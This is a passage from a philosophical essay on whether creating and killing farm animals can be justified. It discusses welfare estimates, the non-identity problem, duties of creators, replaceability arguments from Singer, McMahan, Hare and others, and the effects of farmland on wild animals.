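Policy work can often avoid the problem. *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (2025), a British report, scores the welfare of hens, broilers, pigs, sheep and two kinds of cattle from 0 to 100 and surveys shoppers on what they would pay to raise the scores. A government choosing between two kinds of barn only needs to know which is better. In the hen study, aviaries rank better without any weights, because hens in them have less pain at three of the four levels and about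 the same at the other. The existence argument needs more than a ranking, because hens in the better barn may still have lives that are not worth living.

An average can also mislead, because only a minority of birds suffer the worst pain. The average fast-growing broiler has about half a minute of excruciating pain, but most birds have none, while one that dies of ascites, a build-up of fluid caused by heart failure, has nearly 40 minutes. The existence argument is about whether each animal has grounds for complaint, so even if the average broiler had a life worth living, the argument would not apply to the birds that die this way, and farmers know in advance that some will.

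### Which animals, and how many

The premise is most plausible for cattle that spend their lives on pasture. Norwood's scores support this, and Grilo guesses that grass-fed cattle have positive lives on either set of weights, though nobody had counted their hours of pain when he wrote. The premise is also plausible for pigs with shelter and pasture, and uncertain for slower-growing broilers and cage-free hens. It is probably false for caged hens, veal calves, conventionally farmed pigs and fast-growing broilers, although Norwood gave these broilers a score of 3.

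The parents of those broilers do much worse. Farmers keep them hungry because birds bred to grow so fast would otherwise become too fat to stay healthy and reproduce. The Welfare Footprint Institute estimates that hunger alone causes each female at least 2,000 hours of disabling pain. Europe needs only about 60 million breeders to produce 7.5 billion broilers, but none of those broilers could exist without them.

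The animals that best fit the existence argument are rare. 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* puts annual slaughter at 72 to 77 billion chickens but only 0.3 billion cattle. Cattle are about one in 250 of these animals, and many of them never live wholly on grass. Because cattle live much longer than chickens, they make up a larger share of the animals alive at one time, but still only about 6%.

Most of the world's 8.3 billion laying hens live in cages. More than 98% of chickens and pigs in the United States live on factory farms, as does a somewhat smaller share of cattle, according to Sentience Institute estimates charted by Voronoi. Farmed fish are numerous, but neither Norwood's scores nor the chicken studies cover them. For farmed shrimps, Grilo's total is strongly negative with his own weights and slightly positive with Duffy's, so whether the premise holds for them depends almost entirely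 on the choice of weights.

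## What creators owe to those they create

Even if a created being has a life worth living, its creators may have done wrong in creating it. Kavka (1982), in *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, gave the standard example. A couple conceive a child only because a rich man will pay them $50,000 for it. They sign a legally enforceable contract and hand the child over at birth to be the man's slave. The slave suffers, but his life is worth living.

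The couple plainly did wrong in selling a child. Most people think it was also wrong to conceive him, because of what it did to him. Yet the couple had no way to give this child a better life. Without the contract, they would have had no child or would have conceived one at a different time. Even after a short delay, a different sperm would almost certainly have fertilized the egg, and they would have had a different child.

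### Three claims that cannot all be true

The case brings three plausible claims into conflict:

1. An act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. Creating someone whose life is worth living, and who could not otherwise have existed, does not make them worse off.
3. The couple did wrong in conceiving the child.

If the first two claims are true, conceiving the child made nobody worse off and so was not wrong, which contradicts the third. This is called the non-identity problem because the better-off child the couple might have had is not identical to the slave.

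The farmer who stocked her fields with lame pigs raised the same difficulty, and so do choices that seem unrelated to breeding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes an example of Derek Parfit's in which a community uses up its resources, making life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. But the policy affects who has children with whom, and when. The people who live in the later centuries would never have existed if the community had saved its resources, so it is hard to find anyone whom the policy made worse off.

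Philosophers most often give up the first claim. One way is to take the impersonal view, on which a free child would have been a better outcome than an enslaved one. That helps only if the couple would otherwise have had a free child. If they would have had no child, the contract adds a life worth living, enriches the couple and gives the buyer what he wants, so someone who simply adds up the good might have to approve of it.

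We can also give up the first claim and keep the person-affecting view, because an act might wrong someone without making them worse off. But it is hard to explain how an act could do that.

### Kavka's solution and Boonin's

Kavka looked for a solution in Kant's categorical imperative, one version of which forbids treating rational beings merely as means. This doesn't obviously apply to conceiving a child, since nobody exists yet to be treated as a means. Kavka therefore extended it to forbid bringing rational beings into existence merely as a means. The couple wanted the child only for the money, so they broke the extended rule, whether or not the slave is worse off. Parents who want a child partly to help on the farm need not break it, because they may also want the child for its own sake.

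*The Ethics of Procreation*, a blog post by the philosopher Kazez (2010), sets three conditions for a good explanation of why the couple acted wrongly. It shouldn't require parents to have the best child they could, or oblige anyone to have children. It should also condemn the couple without condemning the enslaved Americans who had children before abolition. Kavka's rule does well on the third condition, since enslaved parents could want their children for the children's own sake.

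But the rule seems to miss another of Kazez's cases. A couple are visiting a state where everyone born there becomes a slave at eighteen. They want a child and have no contraception, so they conceive one there, although they could have waited until they got home. Nobody pays them, and they aren't using the child for anything. Kazez thinks they still do wrong. If so, the wrong can't lie in treating the child's creation merely as a means.

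David Boonin, in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014), accepts the first two claims and rejects the third. His main example is a woman who will have a blind child if she conceives now, but could have a sighted one if she first took a pill every day for two months. She conceives now to avoid the bother, and Boonin concludes that she does nothing wrong. He admits that this is hard to believe, but argues that every way of avoiding the conclusion requires accepting something even harder to believe. Heyd, in *Genethics* (1992), had already defended a more sweeping view, that people deciding whether to create others have no responsibility except to themselves.

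Boonin's reasoning implies that conceiving the slave child was not wrong either, although selling him was. This is harder to accept than his conclusion about the blind child, whose mother may still care for the child as well as anyone could.

### Claims that begin once someone exists

Whether or not it is wrong to conceive a child in order to enslave him, we can still object to keeping him as a slave. Robert Nozick made the general point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He said that once a person exists, others may not do something to him merely because his life would still be worth having on the whole. The person has claims even against people who created him in order to violate those claims.

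Suppose the slave's life is worth +10 to him, and the same child's life would have been worth +40 if he had been freed and treated well.

| What happens to this child | Value of his life to him | Could the couple choose it before conception? | Could the buyer choose it after the birth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not created | No life to value | Yes | No |
| Created and exploited | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Created and treated well | +40 | No | Yes |

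The buyer can free the child, so keeping him as a slave makes the child's life worse by 30. The buyer can't defend this by pointing out that +10 is better than nothing, because he is no longer choosing between +10 and nothing. The couple never had the option of giving this child a life worth +40, so the child can't complain that they deprived him of it.

But suppose the embryo was already in a clinic's freezer when the buyer made his offer. The couple could then have had the same child and raised him themselves, so their choice leaves him 30 worse off. The same is true if they could still cancel the contract after the birth and don't.

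### McMahan on eating animals the nice way

In *Eating animals the nice way*, McMahan (2008) applies this kind of reasoning to what he calls benign carnivorism, in which farmers give animals lives at least as comfortable as they would have in the wild, let them live for a good part of their natural span and then kill them painlessly.

People who accept this practice but reject factory farming usually think that animals' suffering matters much more than their lives. McMahan agrees that an animal loses less by dying than a person does, because its future contains fewer and lesser goods and it has little or no idea of that future. But he points out that we put our pets through painful treatment to save their lives, which makes sense only if the good years ahead can outweigh the pain. If avoiding suffering mattered far more than living on, we ought to kill every animal painlessly before it could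 suffer.

Nobody would accept benign carnivorism with human victims. McMahan imagines a world that limits births to the number needed to replace the dead and is short of organs for transplant. It allows some extra births on condition that doctors will painlessly kill those people at fifty and use their organs. The victims have good lives they would not otherwise have had, but killing them is clearly wrong. McMahan says it is wrong because persons have a right not to be killed.

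McMahan doesn't think animals have that right. Most of us would accept painlessly killing a chimpanzee if its organs would save two five-year-old children, but nobody thinks we may kill one five-year-old to save two others. Perhaps animals have a weaker right, which can be overridden to save a child's life but not to provide a meal. McMahan replies that a right whose strength varied with the interests it protected would hardly differ from a requirement to respect those interests. The disagreement may be mostly about whether to call this protection a right, since either way it takes a weighty reason to justify killing the animal.

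McMahan therefore compares the interests directly. Suppose one animal would provide a single meal for each of twenty people. Each person would gain only the difference in pleasure, for a few minutes, between eating meat and eating a good meal made from plants. The animal would lose several years of life, including several meals a day. McMahan mentions the animal's meals in reply to those who think a philosopher is bound to underrate the pleasure of eating, since animals enjoy eating too. A pig or a steer provides many more than twenty meals, so the real comparison is closer than in his example, but each diner still gains only that small difference in pleasure.

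The comparison is the same even though farmers caused the animal to exist. McMahan argues that nobody has an interest in being created, so creating the animal satisfied no interest of its own. Like Humphreys, he denies that the animal's good life so far entitles the farmer to kill it.

Defenders of the practice can reply that an animal unable to survive in the wild would probably starve or fall to a predator if the farmer released it, so killing it painlessly seems kinder. McMahan answers that someone who creates a dependent animal for his own purposes arguably takes on duties of care. On this view, the farmer must either provide for the animal or not breed it.

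They can also ask us to judge the practice as a whole, which is good for the animal even though it includes a killing that is bad for it. McMahan rejects this with an example about nuclear weapons. It might be permissible to threaten an enemy with annihilation if the threat would probably prevent an attack. But if the enemy attacks anyway, carrying out the threat would kill millions and achieve nothing. We have to judge that act by the reasons that apply at the time, even if the policy it belongs to was a good one.

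### Animals programmed to die

This answer works because breeding and killing are separate acts. McMahan then considers a case in which a single act both creates an animal and determines when it will die. Suppose scientists create a breed of animal whose genes make it die in good health at the age when its meat tastes best. Farmers keep the animals contented and collect the bodies. Nobody kills them, and because the genetic change has no antidote, nobody could have made any of them live longer.

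The table's third option is no longer available, because these animals can only be created with short lives or not created at all. Once they are born, the farmer can never do better by them, so they have no grounds for complaint under Nozick's reply.

McMahan tests this by imagining people programmed to die at fifty with organs healthy enough for transplant. Creating them seems wrong, but he has trouble saying why. It doesn't seem to violate their rights. If every child a couple could have would inherit a gene that causes death at fifty, it would still be permissible for them to have a child. It might be better to create people who would live longer, but in his overcrowded world that would add to the population without supplying any organs. Creating a short-lived class of people is unequal, but he doubts that inequality that is worse for no one could be wrong enough to explain why creating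 them seems wrong. And the people would not simply be used for their organs if doctors took organs only from volunteers, and there might be enough volunteers.

McMahan notes that most of us would want to help parents avoid passing on a naturally occurring gene that killed people at fifty, but we might welcome a similar gene in cattle as a way of getting meat without killing. He isn't sure we should trust that intuition. He finds it hard to see what would be wrong with farming animals programmed to die, though the human case makes him doubt this conclusion. Heikkinen reports that McMahan later told an interviewer he still didn't know whether eating meat was wrong.

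The doubt is reasonable, because here the creators themselves remove the better option. If Kavka's buyer paid a geneticist to produce a child who would die if he ever left the plantation, keeping the child there would deprive him of nothing. If only complaints about what people do after the birth count, a creator can escape them by building the harm in from the start.

### The diner's defence

The person who buys the meat may also have no way to treat the animal better. Podgorski defends meat-eating on this basis in *The Diner's Defence*. He concedes that animals have the same moral status as humans, that death is as bad for them as for us, and that farmers wrong them, which is nearly everything vegetarians usually have to argue for.

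He also concedes that buying meat makes a difference, even though the animal on the shelf is already dead and one purchase will probably change nothing. Suppose that for every ten thousand chickens people buy, farmers raise another ten thousand. Someone who buys one chicken then has a one in ten thousand chance of causing ten thousand more to exist, an average of one more chicken for each one bought. The true average is somewhat lower because extra demand also raises prices, but it is far from zero.

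The shopper, though, causes new animals to exist. Podgorski describes a pig called Dickey, whom a farmer breeds because somebody bought pork. Once Dickey is born, the farmer can give him more room and decline to slaughter him. The shopper could only have bought something else, and then Dickey would never have existed. Podgorski concludes that if Dickey's life is worth living, Dickey has a complaint against the farmer but not against the shopper.

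Podgorski thinks the same is true of humans. You are about to buy a chocolate bar when an infallible oracle tells you that the purchase will set off a chain of events leading to the birth of a boy called Theodore. Theodore's family will abuse him and he will die young, but he will be glad to be alive. If you put the chocolate back, he will never exist. Podgorski thinks you may still buy the chocolate. If Theodore were going to exist anyway and your purchase would only cause him extra abuse, buying it would clearly be wrong. So the long chain of events between you and Theodore can't be what excuses you in the original case.

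A shop might sell two kinds of steak, one from cattle with barely worthwhile lives and one from cattle with much better lives. Buying one kind would bring different cattle into existence than buying the other, so this is the non-identity problem again. Podgorski sides with Boonin and thinks it is permissible to buy either.

Podgorski acknowledges that the defence has limits. It doesn't cover meat from animals whose lives are not worth living, which, on the evidence about chickens and pigs, excludes most of the meat that shops sell. He thinks beef has the best chance of qualifying. The defence also addresses only the objection that shoppers harm animals. Shoppers might still be complicit in what farmers do, or wrong to benefit from it.

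### Heikkinen's objections

Heikkinen accepts the distinction between creating animals and harming existing ones to see where it leads, and one result is that milk is worse than meat. A dairy cow has to give birth to produce milk. She has her first calf at about two and may produce milk until she is four to six, which is long enough for today's demand to affect her. When people keep buying milk, farmers respond partly by making existing cows pregnant again. Those cows can complain about that, whereas Dickey can't complain that someone caused him to exist.

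You might reply that buying milk saves the cow, since the farmer would send her to slaughter if there were no demand for milk. Heikkinen answers that if we have a duty to rescue cows, it would be strangely convenient if we could fulfil it by buying milk but not by blocking the lorries to the slaughterhouse. The cow sent to slaughter would also have a complaint against people who buy her meat, since their demand did not create her.

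Pork has a similar problem. Breeding sows live for one and a half to two years, so demand for pork can mean more litters for sows that are already alive. Dickey's mother might therefore have a complaint against the shopper even if Dickey does not.

How much worse milk is depends on how much repeated insemination and pregnancy harm a cow. Heikkinen grants that they would do far more psychological harm to a woman, but thinks that anyone who gives cows equal moral status can't dismiss the harm to cows altogether. Equal status also has awkward consequences for Podgorski's shopper, who might be permitted to buy a sausage roll but obliged to vote for a ban on slaughter the same day.

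Heikkinen's second objection is that the defence brings back the non-identity problem on a much larger scale. Suppose a government can cut carbon emissions sharply or carry on much as before. Carrying on is a little easier for people alive now and makes life enormously worse after fifty years, but the choice of policy also affects who will be alive then. If nobody can complain about an act that gave them a worthwhile life, nobody in that hotter world can complain about the policy.

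Podgorski suggests that meat differs from other non-identity cases because shoppers don't intend to create anyone, and because buying one of two steaks doesn't prevent them from buying the other. Heikkinen replies that governments setting climate policy don't intend to create anyone either, and that money spent on one steak is not available for anything else. These replies seem right. If we defended the shopper as Podgorski does, we would have to give up one of the main reasons for thinking that we should leave later generations a decent world.

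Heikkinen then imagines a farm with no farmers. A customer orders a chicken online, a machine prints a fertilised egg, and robots do all the remaining work. The bird's rapid growth makes it ill, and its genes cause its heart to stop after a few weeks. Its life is just worth living, and nobody could have given that bird a better one. Heikkinen expects readers to find this disturbing, and suspects that we find the diner's defence attractive partly because it lets us blame farmers.

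Heikkinen's chickens are very like McMahan's programmed animals, which he found hard to object to. But McMahan's animals are contented and the chickens are ill, so some readers may be reacting to the illness.

Heikkinen's last objection concerns the children bred for their kidneys. If the farms were cheap to run, Heikkinen argues, the defence might require breeding these children, not just permit it. Patients who need kidneys could complain if we let them die, while the children would have no complaint if we bred them.

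Heikkinen offers two explanations for why the kidney farms seem so much worse than buying Theodore's chocolate. The first, which Heikkinen thinks is probably right, is that buying the chocolate is also wrong, but we resist saying so because it seems too demanding to hold people responsible for such remote effects of ordinary shopping. The second is that the kidney farm uses the children as means, whereas Theodore's birth is a side effect. If so, being used matters a great deal, and on Podgorski's assumption of equal moral status, it must matter as much for pigs.

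The second explanation fits the cases better. The chocolate company gains nothing from Theodore's abuse, but the pork on the shelf comes from killing the pig. Someone who orders pork is therefore more like Kavka's buyer than like the chocolate customer, even if others do the killing. Heikkinen allows that eating meat might still be permissible, but not on the grounds that the animals would otherwise never have existed.

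### Duties that come with creating

The arguments so far depend on whether an act leaves someone worse off. Chambers, in *A Non-Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, objects that the problem starts from the assumption that creating a person can wrong them only if it affects them badly. Parents' duties don't seem to depend on such a comparison. A mother who neglects her son can't excuse herself by saying that he is still better off than if she had never had him.

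In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argues that parents incur these duties by bringing a person into the world on their own initiative and without his consent. They must make him content with his condition as far as they can, and they may not abandon him to chance or destroy him as if he were something they had made or owned. Leslie Stephen thought the pig owed something for the privilege of living, but on Kant's account the creators have the obligation, at least when they create persons.

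This suggests a better explanation of what Kavka's couple did wrong. They signed a contract that made it impossible for them to look after their child, and then took on a duty to look after him by conceiving him. They were like someone who makes a promise after making sure they can't keep it. The couple in the slave state also do wrong, because they could easily have waited and had a child they could protect. Enslaved parents did not make themselves unable to protect their children, and they could still do for them whatever their masters allowed. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have children, or to have the best child possible.

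The slave, who is glad to be alive, could perhaps forgive the couple, but only if they had wronged him.

Seana Shiffrin gives the lack of consent even more weight. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), she distinguishes between harming someone to save them from a greater harm and harming them to give them an extra benefit. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save his life. But suppose a rich man drops gold bars from a plane as gifts for strangers who are already comfortable, and one bar breaks a man's arm. Shiffrin thinks the donor has wronged the injured man and owes him compensation, even if he is better off overall and glad of the gold.

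Creating a child is more like dropping the gold, because the child was not in any trouble before he existed. Even a happy life brings illness, grief and death, and the child agreed to none of them. Shiffrin thinks having children is morally riskier than most people suppose, though she doesn't conclude that it is always wrong. She also thinks parents may owe their children something for the burdens they have imposed.

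Her argument is less convincing for animals. If an owner takes a dog on a long, uncomfortable drive because it will love the beach, few people would say the owner owes it an apology for harming it without consent. A dog can't consent to anything, so its owner has to decide for it what is worth the discomfort. But this reasoning only covers decisions made for the animal's sake, and a farmer doesn't send a pig to slaughter for the pig's benefit.

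Clare Palmer bases duties to animals on dependence instead of consent. In *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010), she argues that people usually have no duty to feed a hungry wild animal but do have a duty to feed the animals they keep. People owe these animals help because they have made them helpless, by confining them where they can't find food and often by breeding them in ways that leave them unable to manage even if they were free. Her argument supports McMahan's answer to the farmer who says that he can't release his animals. It also explains why the shepherd who bred her own sheepdog has no better excuse for shooting it than the one who took in a stray.

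Whether a duty of care forbids a farmer to kill a healthy animal depends on what the duty includes. If it includes letting the animal live out its life, a farmer who breeds a pig for slaughter takes on a duty he already plans to break, much as Kavka's couple did. If it covers only food, shelter and medical treatment for as long as the animal lives, he can fulfil it and still slaughter the pig.

These duties may also explain why McMahan's programmed cattle trouble us less than his programmed people. Cattle that don't know they will die early can be content, and a good farmer can give them everything they want. People who know they will die at fifty because others wanted their organs probably won't be content, however well their makers treat them. But if contentment is all that creators owe, they could also meet their duty by making people who don't mind dying at fifty.

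## Killing a contented animal and replacing it with another

A duty to keep animals contented would not obviously stop a farmer from killing them. Suppose he keeps one contented pig at a time, kills it painlessly at six months and replaces it with another. He could not afford to feed the second pig without selling the first. The first pig loses years of life, but the second gets a life it would not otherwise have had. Replaceability is the claim that killing a contented being is no loss overall if an equally contented one takes its place.

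This is the impersonal version of the case for use. It depends on how much welfare there is, regardless of who has it, so its defenders don't have to claim that the dead pig benefited from being created or owed anyone its life.

### One pig or twenty

Compare one pig that lives for ten years with twenty pigs that live for six months each, one after another. If every pig has the same level of welfare, *w* per year, the totals are equal:

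One pig: 1 × 10 × *w* = 10*w*

Twenty pigs: 20 × ½ × *w* = 10*w*

The sum leaves out some practical differences. If weaning and slaughter together reduce a pig's welfare by an amount *d*, the totals become 10*w* − *d* for the one long-lived pig and 10*w* − 20*d* for the twenty short-lived ones. On the other hand, young pigs play more than old ones and have fewer stiff joints. If that difference were large enough, the twenty short lives would contain more welfare than the long one, and someone who wanted the highest total would have to prefer them.

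The killing must also be necessary to make room for the next pig. If the farmer could keep both, doing so would produce more total welfare.

### Singer's two ways of counting

Peter Singer formulated the best-known version of the replaceability argument. Delon writes in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* (2016) that Singer sided with Salt against Leslie Stephen in 1975 but changed his mind within a few years, influenced by Parfit's work on future people.

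In *Taking Life*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) distinguishes two forms of utilitarianism. On the *total view*, we should maximise total utility, even if that means creating sentient beings who would not otherwise have existed. On the *prior existence view*, we should maximise the utility only of beings who already exist or will exist whatever we choose.

The farmer's six-month-old pig has nine and a half years left to live if he doesn't kill it. The nineteen pigs that could take its place over those years will exist only if he does. On the prior existence view, those nineteen pigs don't count, so killing the first pig loses nine and a half years of contentment and gains only the meat. On the total view, their contentment counts fully and makes up for the loss. Singer says this view treats sentient beings as if they were receptacles, where breaking one doesn't matter if its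 contents can be moved to another without spilling. He warns against taking the comparison too seriously, because pleasure, unlike a liquid, cannot exist apart from someone who feels it.

Singer doesn't think the argument excuses factory farming. He also thinks that if it holds for animals, it holds for humans at a similar mental level. He imagines parents who order a clone of each newborn child as a source of organs. Technicians alter the clones so that they never develop mentally beyond infancy, nurses keep them happy, and surgeons kill them painlessly when the original children need a heart. If Buddhists were the only people who objected, a modern Leslie Stephen could say that the clones have the strongest interest in the demand for organs. Anyone who accepts the argument for pigs but not for the clones has to find a relevant difference other than species.

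Singer objects that the prior existence view can't explain why it is wrong to leave later generations a ruined world when a different policy would have led to different people being born. He concludes that we must sometimes count those who will exist only if we choose to create them.

McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, replies that Singer can't infer replaceability from this. Choosing which of two people to create is different from choosing whether to save someone or create someone else. If we could either save a 20-year-old, who would then live to 80, or create a new person who would live to 60, both choices would provide sixty years of good life, but few people would think the reasons for each equally strong.

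### Exempting persons

Singer did not want to conclude that people are replaceable too. For most of his career he was a preference utilitarian, meaning he thought we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, and this seemed to let him avoid that conclusion. A self-aware being, which Singer calls a person, usually wants to go on living, and killing it thwarts that desire. An animal that is conscious but not self-aware has no such desire. Singer says that, from the animals' own perspective, killing such an animal in its sleep and replacing it would be no different from letting it sleep and wake.

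It is hard to say which animals this covers. One philosopher who commented on Singer's chapter pointed out that a cow walking towards better grass already wants something she can get only by staying alive. Singer could answer that the farmer might wait until she has eaten and fallen asleep. But then whether it is wrong to kill her would depend on when he does it, which is odd if what she loses is the rest of her life.

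The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the exemption doesn't work even for humans. Utilitarians allow that other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live. Hart asked why new preferences, created to replace the old ones, could not outweigh it too.

Singer replied that creating a preference and then satisfying it achieves nothing in itself. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. On this *debit view*, each new preference is a debt, and satisfying it only cancels that debt. The new person's satisfied desires therefore can't make up for the dead person's thwarted one. The debit view also explains why we should not create a miserable child but need not create a happy one.

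But suppose a woman has a hundred desires in her life and satisfies ninety-nine of them. Her account ends at −1, but it would have stayed at zero if she had never lived. On the debit view, it would have been better if she, and practically everyone else, had never been born. Singer recognised this, and to avoid it he added a second kind of value that does not depend on anyone's preferences. He thought a universe of flourishing people, or one containing only happy sheep, was obviously better than one with no sentient life.

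McMahan argues that this addition brings back the problem it was supposed to solve. If the happiness in a new life can outweigh the new person's unmet desires, then enough happiness in enough new lives can outweigh one existing person's desire to live. Singer could avoid this by holding that no amount of happiness outweighs an unmet desire. But then it would be wrong to have children, because every child will have some desires that nobody can satisfy.

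McMahan also thinks the debit view is wrong about desire. We start life with hardly any desires, and we later come to want things that give us reasons to live, such as finishing a book or seeing a child grow up. If satisfying those desires only cancelled a debit, achieving these things would not be good for us.

Singer (2025), in the *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, largely concedes the point. He writes that McMahan "ably indicates the difficulties" of the combined view, and explains that his doubts about preference utilitarianism began around the time the book was due at the publisher. He is now a hedonistic utilitarian, who holds that pleasure and suffering are what matter.

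Delon observes that this leaves Singer without his old reasons for treating persons as irreplaceable. On the total version of hedonism, people are replaceable in principle, though they are harder to replace because their lives are rich and killing them frightens and grieves others. McMahan adds that the move from preferences to pleasure doesn't determine whether people are replaceable, since a hedonist who counted only beings whose existence was already settled could deny that anyone is.

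### Hare's case for eating some meat

R. M. Hare, Singer's teacher at Oxford and a self-described "demi-vegetarian", accepted the conclusion more readily. In the passages Delon quotes, Hare argues that we wrong animals only if we harm them overall, and that we should judge the whole process of raising and killing them. In his view, if the animals are happy while they live, the process does them more good than harm, since a short happy life is better for an animal than none. He said he would choose the life of a trout on a small English fish farm over that of almost any wild fish, and over never existing.

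So far, this repeats the existence argument. But Hare also thought we should maximise the total satisfaction of preferences, which means asking how many animals of each species, including our own, we ought to cause to exist. He concluded that in some places, especially where the land is poor for crops, traditional organic farming satisfies the most preferences. If he is right, utilitarians would have a duty to support it there, not just permission.

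Hare needs this second part of the argument because he allows that a harm is wrong if some alternative has a better balance of good over harm. Letting the pig in the sty grow old is such an alternative, and he can reject it only by counting the pigs that would then never live. Once he counts them, the two options are equal for the animals, and the diners' pleasure, however slight, is enough to break the tie. When McMahan compared a few minutes of extra enjoyment at dinner with years of an animal's life, the years of life easily outweighed the enjoyment, but in Hare's comparison the lives of the animal's successors already make up for its loss.

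### What the dead animal loses

The simplest reply is that a new animal's life doesn't make up for what the killed animal lost. A pig killed at six months loses nine and a half years of rooting, dozing and company. Delon quotes Singer and Jim Mason's observation that even humanely raised cattle die very young, before they have matured, mated or cared for calves.

A utilitarian can agree with some of this. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* argues that one individual's gain may outweigh another's loss without cancelling it, so we can still regret the loss for the sake of the one who suffered it. This answers the charge that utilitarians see animals as mere containers. But a farmer could regret the pig's death in this way and still kill it.

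McMahan gives the loss more weight than that. He thinks the strength of an individual's present interest in a future good depends on how great the good will be and on how closely the individual's present mind is connected to its future mind, through such things as memories and plans. Continuity of consciousness alone is enough to give it some interest. If you knew that someone would erase all your memories and character in the next hour and then torture you, you would still have reason to fear the torture. But on this view, a being with few other connections to its future has only a weak interest in living on.

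McMahan also believes that we have some reason to create happy beings, but that this is weaker than the reason to give the same benefit to someone with an interest in it. He offers no numbers, but we can see what the argument turns on by inventing some. Suppose we multiply the good in the pig's future by a connection factor *c*, between 0 and 1, and the good in its successors' lives by a creation factor *k*. Both amounts of good are nine and a half years, so:

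Reason to spare the pig: 9.5*c*

Reason to replace it: 9.5*k*

The farmer may replace the pig only if *k* is larger than *c*. If *k* is 0.1, he may replace it when *c* is 0.05 but should spare it when *c* is 0.3. Pigs remember places and recognise one another, so their *c* is probably well above a newborn infant's, but nobody knows how to measure *c* or *k*.

McMahan therefore thinks some animals are replaceable in some circumstances, most clearly when two individuals can't both live and the replacement's life would be much better. People have far stronger interests in their futures, but he admits that enough happy replacements could outweigh even those. So he adds a constraint against killing that is separate from this weighing and is stronger for individuals with higher moral status. Without such a constraint, he says, a utilitarian must allow killing an innocent person to bring some large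 number of contented animals into existence.

### Utilitarians who reject replaceability

Tatjana Višak thinks that utilitarians can reject the argument without adding constraints. She denies that creating an animal can benefit it. In *Killing Happy Animals* (2013), as Delon summarises it, she therefore argues that we should make animals as happy as possible while they live, but have no reason to create as many happy animals as possible. On this view, the prospect of future pigs gives the farmer no reason to kill the present one.

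Like Salt's objection, her view cannot easily explain why it is wrong to breed the calf that will live in agony. We can object to its suffering once it exists, but by then it may be too late to do anything about it.

*The Logic of the Larder* (2019), a chapter of the book *Duty and the Beast*, proposes a principle that avoids this. An outcome is morally good, meaning that bringing it about is either a duty or more than duty requires, only if failing to bring it about would be bad for someone. Not breeding a contented pig is bad for no one, so breeding one is not morally good in this sense. Failing to prevent the suffering calf's birth is bad for the calf, so preventing it can be morally good. But the principle doesn't easily explain why the farmer who bought lame pigs should have chosen the healthy breed, because it isn't clear who her failure to do so was bad for.

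*Against Animal Replaceability* accepts the total view and focuses on the act of killing. It argues that a good can make up for the killing only if the killing causes it, and that a new pig's life results from a series of acts, including breeding and feeding, not from the killing alone. This rules out the replacement defence for a farmer who kills a pig and merely hopes to breed another. The argument is less convincing where the sale of one carcass pays for the next piglet, because the killing is then part of a plan and the farmer can ask us to judge the whole plan.

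### What eating animals does to our view of them

John and Sebo (2020), in *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals*, accept replaceability in theory but oppose acting on it. They are classical utilitarians, so they agree that if farming contented animals really did the most good, we would be permitted and perhaps required to support it. But they think people who try to apply this reasoning will do more harm than people who follow a simple rule against eating animals.

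Part of their evidence comes from psychology. Brock Bastian and colleagues asked people to rate thirty-two animals on ten mental capacities and to say how willing they would be to eat each one. The more edible people considered an animal, the less of a mind they tended to attribute to it (a correlation of −0.42). Two experiments suggest that treating an animal as food can change how people see it, which the correlation alone can't show because people may just avoid eating animals they already think clever. In one, people who had just eaten dried beef rated a cow's claim to moral concern at 5.57 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.08 for people who had eaten nuts. In the other, people read about a tree kangaroo from Papua New Guinea, and those who learned that the locals regard it as food thought it less able to suffer.

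The effect was small, half a point on a scale minutes after a snack, and nobody knows how long it lasts. The researchers also did not compare meat from contented animals with meat from factory farms. A person who pays extra for pasture-raised pork may well think more about pigs than most diners do.

John and Sebo also worry that such people don't keep to their own standard. In a 2015 study, "conscientious omnivores", who say they eat meat only from well-treated animals, reported breaking their diet more often than vegetarians did and feeling less guilty about it. People can easily tell themselves that a restaurant probably buys from decent farms. John and Sebo expect whole societies to lapse too. Producers who keep animals well have higher costs, so competition pushes standards down, and when slaughter is legal, people infer that most others approve of it.

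The study doesn't show that the rule made the vegetarians better at keeping to their diet, since people who can stick to a strict rule may be the ones who choose it. Still, most shops sell very little meat from animals that had good lives, so even a modest tendency to make exceptions would lead people to buy a good deal of meat from animals that didn't. The argument is weaker for someone who eats only meat from pigs they keep at home.

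### Land, wild animals and other ways to make welfare

Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan argued in 2005 that farming is a poor way to increase the number of happy animals. Farm animals eat crops, crops need land, and cleared land supports fewer wild animals. Reducing Suffering's *Crop cultivation and wild animals* reports their estimate that an extra hectare of crops prevents 30 life-years of wild mammals and birds. Counting reptiles, amphibians and other vertebrates could make the number many times higher.

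To get a sense of scale, assume that the figure is for one year's cultivation and that raising a pig takes a twentieth of a hectare more than growing plant food to replace the pork. Then the pig's half-year of life costs one and a half years of wild life:

0.05 × 30 = 1.5

The pork still increases total welfare if a year of a pig's life contains more than three times as much welfare as a year of the typical displaced animal's life. That animal is probably something like a mouse or a small bird.

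The estimate also assumes that wild animals have lives worth living. Reflective Disequilibrium (2013), a blog, points out that if most of them don't, the conclusion reverses, because meat-eating improves matters by destroying their habitat. Some people take this pessimistic view because many wild animals die soon after birth, though the blog remains agnostic. It adds that even on Matheny and Chan's assumptions, the result depends on the meat. If we count only mammals and birds, eating chicken increases the number of animals and eating other meats reduces it. This is a problem for defenders of farming, because chickens are also the farmed land animals whose lives are most often not worth living.

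The land used to grow feed also matters. By the blog's figures, cropland produces about 650 grams of plant carbon per square metre a year and temperate forest about 1,250, so clearing a forest for feed roughly halves the food at the bottom of the food chain. But Reducing Suffering cites a study in which farmland in the American Midwest was as productive as temperate forest and about twice as productive as prairie.

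If insects are sentient, the effects on them could outweigh everything else. Reducing Suffering assumes that there are ten million insects per hectare and that farming changes this number by 5%. The 0.48 hectares that grow crops for an average American would then change the total by about 240,000 insect-years annually, but it is unclear, according to the site, whether this would be an increase or a decrease.

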